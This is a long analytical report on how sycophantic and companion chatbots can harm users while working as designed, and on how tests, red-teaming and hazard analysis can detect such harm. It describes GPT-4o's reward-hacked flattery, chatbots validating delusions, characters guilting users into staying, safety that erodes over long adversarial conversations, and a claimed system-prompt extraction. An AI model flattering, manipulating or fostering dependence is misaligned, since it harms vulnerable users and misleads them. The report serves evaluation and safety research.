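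Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the case as reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a feedback mechanism to win superficial approval. This is a fair description of the training process, but it can make the model sound responsible, when OpenAI chose the feedback and how much weight to give it.

OpenAI's written instructions may also have conflicted with each other. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's system prompt, which reportedly told the model to "match the user's vibe". A model can match someone's tone without agreeing with their claims, but it could easily do both. If the prompt was genuine, it may have encouraged behaviour that the Model Spec forbade.

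The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

In one respect, the return to GG is better evidence of a design choice than the release of HH. OpenAI may not have realised how much HH would flatter people, but it knew about GG's flattery when it made GG the default again. The company may still not have wanted the flattery. It seems to have accepted some in exchange for a more capable model, and it adjusted the system prompt to reduce it.

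If GPT-4o caused serious harm, GG and other versions probably contributed more than HH, which was in general use for only a few days. The strange emails to Altman also began before HH's release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that flattery caused the crises, since some of the people may have been becoming ill anyway.

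### A model of delusional spiralling

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery alone could turn a doubt into a conviction. The simulated user is perfectly rational and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In one example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are safe in the model, but she starts out believing there is only a 50% chance of that.

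Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if this means inventing it.
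4. The user updates her beliefs on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each report of danger multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report takes her from 50% to 60% sure, and a second takes her to 69%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12, she is over 99% sure. As she becomes more worried, she states the worry more often, and a sycophantic chatbot then gives her more support for it.

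Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented it to please the user, so false information did not account for all of them.

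The first of two remedies the researchers tried was a chatbot that could flatter but not lie. When a user says vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports her is 1 − 0.6², so this chatbot can report supporting evidence 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Because 64% is more than half, a user who keeps voicing the false belief will tend to drift further towards it without hearing anything untrue. Spirals were less common than before the remedy, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased.

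The second remedy was to warn the user, who then tried to work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. This greatly reduced the number of spirals. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels they became rarer because the flattery was easier to spot. Some extra risk remained even with both remedies, because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

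The remaining risk to a warned user is small. By Bayes' rule, she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter for a product this popular, and quote Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

The model shows how a spiral could happen without any irrationality, but not how often real people spiral. The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, whereas a real one can ask a doctor or a friend. Most people also start with firmer beliefs about vaccines than the simulated user does, and spirals were rarer when the initial belief in the truth was stronger. Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. This seems too strong, because a stubborn person who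 ignored the chatbot would reason less well but be safer.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but it may not prevent dependence, because someone who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

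OpenAI also changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. Shapira and colleagues similarly propose penalizing agreement with a user's false belief just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better. GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and testing, part of the improvement may come from the model learning what the graders penalise.

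Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a further update in October 2025, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for users in distress.

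The commercial pressure remained. That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman had also announced a version that would behave more like GPT-4o and, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), could act like a friend, but "only if you want".

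### The users who fought to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work. One creative professional said losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. Many users also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to what most users thought.

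In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's appeal, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1% of users could still be about 100,000 people.

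Some users who had formed relationships with GPT-4o found GPT-5.2 cold, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged such relationships. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. But users may have been wrong about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, disputes the popular explanation that the newer models had become less empathetic.

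Distrust of OpenAI was another reason. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. Slightly more of them were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company than about users' experiences of GPT-4o.

The protests are hard to interpret as evidence about harm, because people defend products that help them but may also defend products they have come to depend on. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers such attachment a safety concern in itself. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule but left it available to developers. Some users used that access to train their own copies, which may well have kept the flattery.

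## What tests and red-teaming can detect

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to start testing new models for sycophancy. This suggests that testers can look for harms from chatbots working as designed much as they look for malfunctions, provided they know which harms to test for.

### How a harmful chatbot can pass every test

The case against relying on tests has four steps:

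1. A test needs an oracle, a standard for deciding whether an output passes or fails.
2. A company that tests its own chatbot usually takes the oracle from its written rules, or from the metrics it uses to choose between versions.
3. Harm by design comes from behaviour that meets those rules or that those metrics favour.
4. A test that uses the same rules or metrics will therefore pass the behaviour that does the harm.

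Suppose a companion app's rules let characters express sadness when a user leaves. A tester sends 10,000 goodbyes and checks each reply against the rules. The tester will find replies that threaten or insult the user, but replies in which a character says it will be lonely will pass because the rules allow them. If the tester sent a million goodbyes, they would find rarer breaches, but the replies about loneliness would still pass.

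The argument depends mostly on whether testers borrow their standards in this way, and some evidence suggests that they do. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming prompt collections. Those who reused an existing collection often inherited its definition of harm. AdvBench, a widely used collection, defines harm as a violation of the model's own safety constraints. Most interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what companies do. But OpenAI has also built tests from the statements in its Model Spec.

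Tests and red-teaming can detect some harms from chatbots that are working as designed. The GPT-4o update did well on how often users returned, but it violated OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy, so a test for sycophancy could have caught the problem. People who read transcripts can also notice problems that no rule mentions, as OpenAI's expert testers partly did.

### Writing a test after someone has named the harm

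The main reply to the argument is that testers can choose a different standard for what counts as a failure. Once someone has described a harm by design, testers can define it as a failure and look for it. De Freitas and colleagues did this by sending goodbye messages to companion apps, without needing to see the companies' rules.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test many models for "dark patterns", design tricks that get people to act against their own intentions. Its 660 prompts were designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's products, posing as a friend to keep the user, and sycophancy. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models, including some of those under test, judged the answers. On average, 48% of answers showed the pattern being tested, with rates of 77% for posing as a friend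 and 13% for sycophancy.

The 48% average combines different problems. The most common pattern, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or rephrased, which may often be plain inaccuracy. Another category is harmful content that the user requested, which is closer to misuse. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the models' answers alone cannot establish that. The prompts were adversarial, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

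Later researchers concentrated on companionship. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, used 368 prompts to look for 31 behaviours, and sorted replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or were neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models they tested. Such replies are not always harmful, since a warm reply may be what a grieving person needs. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes a set of 100 prompts about risks such as over-attachment and isolation, each tested in a single exchange. Dependence develops over weeks, so one exchange can show that a chatbot encourages it but not whether users become dependent.

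*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent benchmark. It draws on 26 benchmarks for its 809 criteria, 460 describing desirable behaviour and 349 describing harmful behaviour. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A language model played the user in conversations of up to six exchanges with ten recent models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

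The ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. For psychological harms, they avoided it in 44.6%. They encouraged dependence more often with teenage users than with adults.

In one scenario, a learner who can't decide between design and programming courses wants the chatbot to choose, and may press harder because the enrolment deadline is near. The chatbot passes if it invites the learner to weigh their own interests. Many people would rather have a straight recommendation, so a low score partly reflects a disagreement about what chatbots are for. The simulated users were also unusually insistent. Reviewers on the project judged that users put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of a sample of conversations, so the 53.1% figure is not an estimate for everyday chats.

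With these benchmarks, testers can measure pleading, flattery and invitations to dependence without the maker's help, and can compare models on them. However, someone must first identify a behavior as harmful and persuade others that it is. For companion chatbots, that often happened only after users had complained or been harmed.

### Why sycophancy scores disagree

Researchers have written more tests for sycophancy than for most harms by design, but their results conflict. SycEval mainly measures whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image when criticism would be fair. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least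 on ELEPHANT.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each benchmark fixes the length of the conversation and the wording of the user's objection, though either could change the score. It cites a finding that asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

Researchers also often test a model through the programming interface meant for developers, while most people use an app or website whose maker adds a system prompt and other features. In a review that Klem and Peters cite, 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on developer access.

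Klem and Peters compared the two for four chatbots. They used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Klem and Peters scored each reply for validating the poster, softening criticism and accepting the poster's account of events. They also presented another 1,000 conflicts from each side's point of view and counted how often a chatbot absolved both people. The table combines all four measures.

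| Chatbot | Sycophantic through developer access | Sycophantic in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A company or regulator that relied on developer access would have underestimated sycophancy in three of the four products. The comparison does not show the cause, which could be a system prompt, a different model version or something else. Softened criticism is also sometimes only politeness. Still, the result is a good reason to test the finished product, especially for harm by design, because makers of companion apps often build their characters through instructions added to the model.

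### Whether the scores predict harm

A benchmark score measures what a chatbot writes. To predict harm, it would also have to correlate with what happens to the people who read it, and there is little evidence that it does. Kran et al., Kaffee et al., and Archiwaranguprok et al. scored replies but did not follow any users. In the medical trial by Bean et al., models' exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with a model's help.

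The experiments on goodbyes give another reason for caution. People chatted longer when the character wanted to say one more thing, and were much more likely to say they would quit when it described physically holding them back. A judge looking for manipulation would probably still rate the physical restraint as worse.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) introduces a validated questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Chatbots rated more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic, but not more trustworthy. If this pattern holds more widely, a sycophantic reply doesn't necessarily gain the user's trust, and a test that counts such replies may misjudge their influence.

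Averaging many tests into a single score makes the results even harder to interpret. The well-known HELM Safety suite combines five benchmarks this way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' answers far better than a single dimension did, so two models with equal scores may be unsafe in different ways.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights chatbots' failures in adolescent mental health scenarios by how many young people might encounter them. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the weighted burden of failures for one OpenAI model was about 14 times that of an Anthropic model. The weights include each product's estimated share of users, so part of the gap may reflect ChatGPT's popularity. The paper states that its index does not estimate how many people come to harm.

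A more direct approach is to test chatbots with human participants. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes conversations on topics such as planning a trip, in which researchers planted manipulative suggestions at set points. After each suggestion, participants either chose between named options or accepted or declined the chatbot's proposal. This measures whether the manipulation changed a decision, which a judge cannot determine from the chatbot's text. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues from 28 case studies that evaluators should routinely include human participants and track their outcomes over time.

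### What red-teamers assume about users

Red-teaming began in military exercises where a team played the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Many people who red-team chatbots still imagine an opponent. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 treated the work as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for ones that make a model misbehave. They often measured success by the share of attacks that worked. Nineteen concentrated on single prompts, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

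A companion chatbot might misbehave when a user says good night. A red team that looks for clever attacks has no reason to send such an ordinary message.

Red-teamers also tend to stop too early to learn about harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that exercises end as soon as harmful text appears and rarely include a comparison with what people could do without the model. They are writing about misuse, but the objection applies to companion chatbots too. A red-teamer can show that a character is able to plead, but to learn whether the pleading makes anyone lose sleep, researchers would have to compare its users with people whose character doesn't plead.

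A company could also pay people to play lonely subscribers, which would probably uncover some behaviour that prompt collections miss. But Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, point out that a tester who is only acting does not become dependent or lose hope, so the harm never occurs during the test. Although medical schools have long used actors as patients to train clinicians, Steenstra and colleagues say no study has shown that such exercises can detect or predict harm from treatment.

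### The people a test leaves out

Before they begin, testers draw up a threat model, which lists the harms, attacks and situations they will consider. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model covers and the people a product reaches.

Medicine has precedents for testing that was sound for the people it included but underrepresented others. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. Researchers reported in 2020 that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

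Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in AI by giving 75 harmful requests to an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automatic classifier found no unsafe responses in English and 35 among the 375 in the other languages (9.3%). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 770 times. The exact rates are much less certain, because no native speaker checked the responses and some of the errors may come from the translation or the classifier.

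Gaikwad also argues that automated testing cannot discover a kind of harm that is missing from its list, since searching the list more thoroughly won't reveal an omission. His experiment doesn't test this, because he used the same list of harms in every language. It does show that a check can be quick once somebody has thought of the missing group, as the whole run took about two hours on an ordinary computer. He wants evaluators from outside the developers' circles to help identify what is missing. For a companion app, they might include someone who works with bereaved people, or a parent whose teenager has stopped sleeping.

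### Long conversations

Many chatbot harms reportedly developed over weeks, while many tests last for one exchange. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

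The researchers first explored short conversations exhaustively. At each step, the model whose turn it was wrote two alternative messages, so 11 steps produced 2¹¹, or 2,048, conversations. They repeated this ten times for each combination of model and request, then ran 2,500 much longer conversations for each combination.

| Point in the conversation | Share of replies the classifier judged safe |
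|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply | 38–61% |
| Fifty-first reply | 15–44% |

The ranges cover the six combinations of model and request. In the longer conversations, the replies became less safe even as the classifier labeled more of the simulated user's messages harmless. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely, though a harmless-looking message may still serve a harmful aim.

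Testing two requests on three fairly small models can't show how a large commercial chatbot behaves, and real users are seldom so persistent. Nobody checked the classifier's labels by hand. But the drop is very large, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its own safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Testers can find this kind of malfunction by running longer conversations.

### Simulated patients

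Long conversations also let testers look for replies that are harmless to most people but bad for someone in a particular state of mind. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to take a risk. A language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

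Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. They were lower when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult who wanted the same things. The worst results came when ordinary support reinforced the user's problem, for example when a chatbot validated the beliefs of someone losing touch with reality. This is close to harm by design, because developers train chatbots to be supportive. Each of these replies might well pass a developer's own tests, whereas Weilnhammer and colleagues judged them by a standard from psychiatry.

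That standard is imprecise. When 27 clinicians rated some of the same exchanges, their scores correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge model therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians disagree a good deal about what is concerning. The researchers also used developer access, so they did not test the finished products.

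Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested products people use. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, at two levels of severity, in 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. A judge model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general assistants.

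The difference between companions and assistants is less clear-cut than those averages suggest. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, averaged 12.0 flags, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. The researchers deliberately included a bullying character among the three from Character.AI, which may have raised the companions' average. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but that doesn't show whether the judge model applied them correctly. Two of the six rejected the definition of substituting for professional care, one of the flags most relevant to companions that work as intended.

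Steenstra and colleagues tested how AI therapy could harm patients by simulating the patients. They created 15 patients with alcohol use disorder and ran 369 therapy sessions with six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Character.AI. After each message, the model playing the patient updated ratings of the patient's hopelessness, craving and other states from 1 to 5. Between sessions, it wrote an account of the patient's week, which could include a relapse or a decision to quit therapy. This method can reveal a decline that no single reply would show. In the simulations, some chatbots validated patients' delusions.

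A simulated patient's hopelessness is a number generated by a language model. The doubts that Steenstra and colleagues raise about human actors apply at least as strongly to software, which has no life outside the test. The patients' realism also varies. Clinicians found 80% of the exchanges in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues broadly plausible or genuine, while *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation of another simulated test, reports mixed ratings. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients got better results from the models than people did. Simulation therefore works well for finding worrying behaviour but gives poor estimates of how many people that behaviour harms.

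### How many chats are enough

Even a perfect judge would miss some harms because they are rare. Suppose testers hold 3,000 chats and see no case of a particular harm. If the true rate is *p* per chat, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of chats gives roughly the same limit. An app with ten million chats a day could pass this test and still produce up to 10,000 harmful chats daily.

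Smaller tests leave much more uncertainty. Gaikwad found no unsafe English responses to one set of 50 requests, but the true rate could be as high as 7.1% by his slightly more cautious formula. All such upper limits also assume that the test chats resemble real ones and that the judge would recognise the harm.

To find out whether a new version does more harm than the old one, a company has to compare two groups. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of users harmed by each version, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

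(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% (80% power). If the new version doubles the share of users harmed from 0.15% to 0.3%, the company needs roughly 15,600 people per group. It would expect about 23 cases in the group using the old version and 47 in the group using the new one.

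Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for safety studies, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. In the sample-size formula, this means replacing 0.84, the value for 80% power, with 1.645, which increases the required sample size. An imperfect measure of harm increases it much further.

| How well staff can identify harmed users | People per group at 80% power | People per group at 95% power |
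|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 15,600 | 25,900 |
| They miss half the cases | 31,300 | 51,900 |
| They find every case but wrongly flag 1% of other users | 85,900 | 142,400 |

A large chatbot company could easily enrol that many people in an A/B test, though a university team usually couldn't. But even with a million users, a company can't learn about harm if it measures only their ratings and visits. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an increase in harm would matter and then show that the true increase is smaller.

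A company that measures the wrong thing can mistake evidence of harm for evidence of success. Suppose it runs an A/B test that gives two versions of a companion chatbot to 100,000 people each, and 20% of those with the old version come back every day. The new version makes 500 people dependent who would otherwise have visited a few times a week, so its daily return rate is 20.5%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The test has detected the dependence quite reliably, but if the company counts return visits as success, it will record the change as an improvement and release the new version.

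### What each method catches well

Tests are much better at finding malfunctions than harms from chatbots working as designed, because the maker has usually written down what the chatbot should do. A tester with Air Canada's policy page could have found its chatbot's error about bereavement fares by asking a single question.

| Method | What it catches well |
|---|---|
| Fixed questions scored against rules or known answers | False statements, broken rules, and old faults that return after an update |
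| Red-teaming | Safeguards that fail under deliberate pressure |
| Long simulated conversations | Safeguards that weaken, and rules that a model gradually abandons |
| Simulated vulnerable users | Supportive replies that reinforce a known psychological problem |
| Benchmarks for manipulation, sycophancy and dependence | Differences between products or versions in behaviour that someone has already named |
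| A/B tests | Small changes in whatever the company has chosen to measure |

Tests are most likely to miss rare malfunctions that no tester thinks to provoke, such as a support bot inventing a policy to explain an unusual bug. If a bot did this once in every 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 typical conversations would miss it about 74% of the time.

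## Hazard analysis and audits of design decisions

A larger test would catch more of the rare malfunctions, but someone has to examine the design and the decisions behind it to find harm that the maker's own rules allow. Engineers do this through hazard analysis, and auditors can do it by reviewing a company's records.

### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that engineers use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. Older methods usually start with a part that breaks and trace what follows. With STPA, analysts start with the harm they want to prevent and look for commands or decisions that could lead to it, whether or not anything breaks.

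*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) counts any violation of something a stakeholder values as a loss, so hazard analysis can cover a user's loss of freedom or privacy as well as injury and death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Dobbe points out that this definition limits hazards to states the system should never be in, and leaves designers free to choose how to prevent them.

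When a subscriber to a hypothetical companion app hasn't opened it for three days, a scheduling program picks a time and the app sends a message from the character to the subscriber's phone.

In step 1, analysts list the losses and hazards. The losses here might be:

- L1: A user's mental health gets worse.
- L2: A user loses the freedom to end the relationship.
- L3: The company loses its subscribers' trust.

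Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: The app keeps contacting someone who is trying to stop using it.
- H2: The app draws someone back when using it is bad for them, such as in the middle of the night.

The analysts also draw a boundary around what the company can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to a firm repairing a roof, which can put up a fence on that roof but not on the neighbour's. For the app, the boundary includes the messages, the scheduling program and the staff's targets, but not the user's job or friends.

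In step 2, they map the control loops, in which a controller (a person, team or program) acts on something below it and gets feedback.

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Product team | Set a target for daily users | Usage figures |
| Product team | Scheduling program and character | Choose the style of message and the measure the program maximises | A/B test results |
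| Scheduling program | Contact with the user | Sends a message at a chosen time | Whether the user opens the app |

All the feedback is about whether people come back. Nobody in the company learns why a user stopped.

In step 3, analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The next table shows these for one control action, sending a message.

| Way the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
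|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't send a message | An inactive user hears nothing | Neither |
| It sends one | The character says it is lonely to a user who left because she felt dependent | H1 |
| It sends one at the wrong time | The message arrives at one in the morning, when this user most often responds | H2 |
| It goes on for too long | Messages continue for months although the user ignores them all | H1 |

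People can take unsafe control actions too. For example, managers might keep the target for daily users after complaints about the messages rise.

In step 4, analysts work out why an unsafe action might happen. Dobbe lists four conditions for safe control, taken from system safety. The controller must be able to act and to observe what is happening, and it needs an adequate model of what it controls and a goal that includes safety constraints. The scheduling program meets only the first condition. Its goal is to get users to open the app. It can observe that a user is absent but not why, and its model treats every absence as forgetfulness. If a user opens the app at one in the morning to apologise to the character, the program records a success and sends more messages like that one. The product team sees the return rate rise and keeps the design.

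The app contacts people who are trying to leave. The program picks the time most likely to get a response, the language model writes in character, and the filter finds nothing that the rules forbid, so an engineer who inspected each part for faults would find none.

Rismani and colleagues add a type of scenario for AI, in which a system's capabilities grow faster than its safeguards. Suppose a company gives its chatbot characters better memory. A character can now use a reminder to ask an inactive user how her divorce is going, but nobody reviews the reminder feature because nobody has changed it.

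From these scenarios, the analysts write requirements:

1. When a user mutes the character or says they are leaving, the program stops all messages until they return.
2. The program stops after two unanswered messages and sends none at night.
3. Messages never suggest that the character is sad, hurt or waiting.
4. The product team doesn't choose messages by return rate alone. It also asks users who came back whether they are glad they did.
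5. Staff repeat the analysis whenever the model or its memory changes.

Testers can check the rules about messages by running the app, so the analysis gives them a standard that the company's own rules did not. But no test of the chatbot's output would show whether the product team and staff were following the requirements set for them.

The example is easier than real work would be, since researchers had already shown that companion apps plead with users. The result also depends heavily on which losses the analysts list. If they had listed only injuries and lost subscribers, and left out the freedom to end the relationship, they might have accepted months of unanswered messages as merely annoying.

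### What applications to AI have found

Engineers have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes. None of the published applications described here involves a companion chatbot.

Rismani and colleagues studied three systems: a hospital program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps of STPA carried over to AI, but that they had to consider a broader range of losses. For the image generators, they listed lost creativity and diversity as well as lost efficiency. They designed their adapted method, PHASE, for harms that people disagree about, unlike aeroplane crashes, which nearly everyone agrees should be prevented.

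They identified several kinds of possible unsafe actions. An insulin pump might release too little insulin, which would be a malfunction. Developers might set a filter's threshold so that it lets harmful images through, and a team might get incomplete safety requirements from another team. The choice of threshold is similar to harm by design, because the filter would be working as its developers set it.

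Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed one scenario in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. He found both technical and organisational causes. For example, the staff responsible for shutting the agent down might lack the authority to overrule managers who wanted the research finished. Mylius argues that an advantage of STPA is that analysts can find dangers even when processes are "operating as-designed". He also found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

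There is little evidence that STPA works better than these informal methods. Mylius found causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit, but that argument was a sketch, never meant to be complete. Rismani and colleagues had the lead author carry out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and experts' opinions. Neither study had a second team analyze the same system with a different method, or followed a product to see whether the analysis prevented harm.

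Mylius cites a more practical result from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to examine the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight. Everyone also wanted to keep that service running, whereas a companion app's product team may not want to find out that its best-performing message is a hazard.

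Another obstacle is cost, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes as the main limit on the use of STPA, rather than its value. Language models could do part of the work, but this would bring new hazards. For example, a tool might email its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. To address the difficulty of learned behaviour, *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to systems trained by reinforcement learning. Rismani and colleagues instead drew the boundaries of their analysis around the development process, because developers control the data and design choices but not what a model learns from them.

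Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method have one or two people try STPA, compare the hazards they find with those already known, and record the cost. A companion app's reminders would suit such a trial because they are a small feature with a clear metric.

### Three kinds of audit

A company that does its own hazard analysis can ignore the result. An auditor from outside the team can report what the company did, but the report's value depends on what the auditor compares those actions with.

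Suppose the company in the example tried three messages, each on 100,000 inactive users. The figures are invented.

| Message | Users who returned within a day | Users who muted the character |
|---|---|---|
| A plain reminder | 6% | 1% |
| News of a new feature | 7% | 1% |
| The character says it has been lonely | 9% | 3% |

The product team released the message about loneliness, because the company's launch rule considers only returns.

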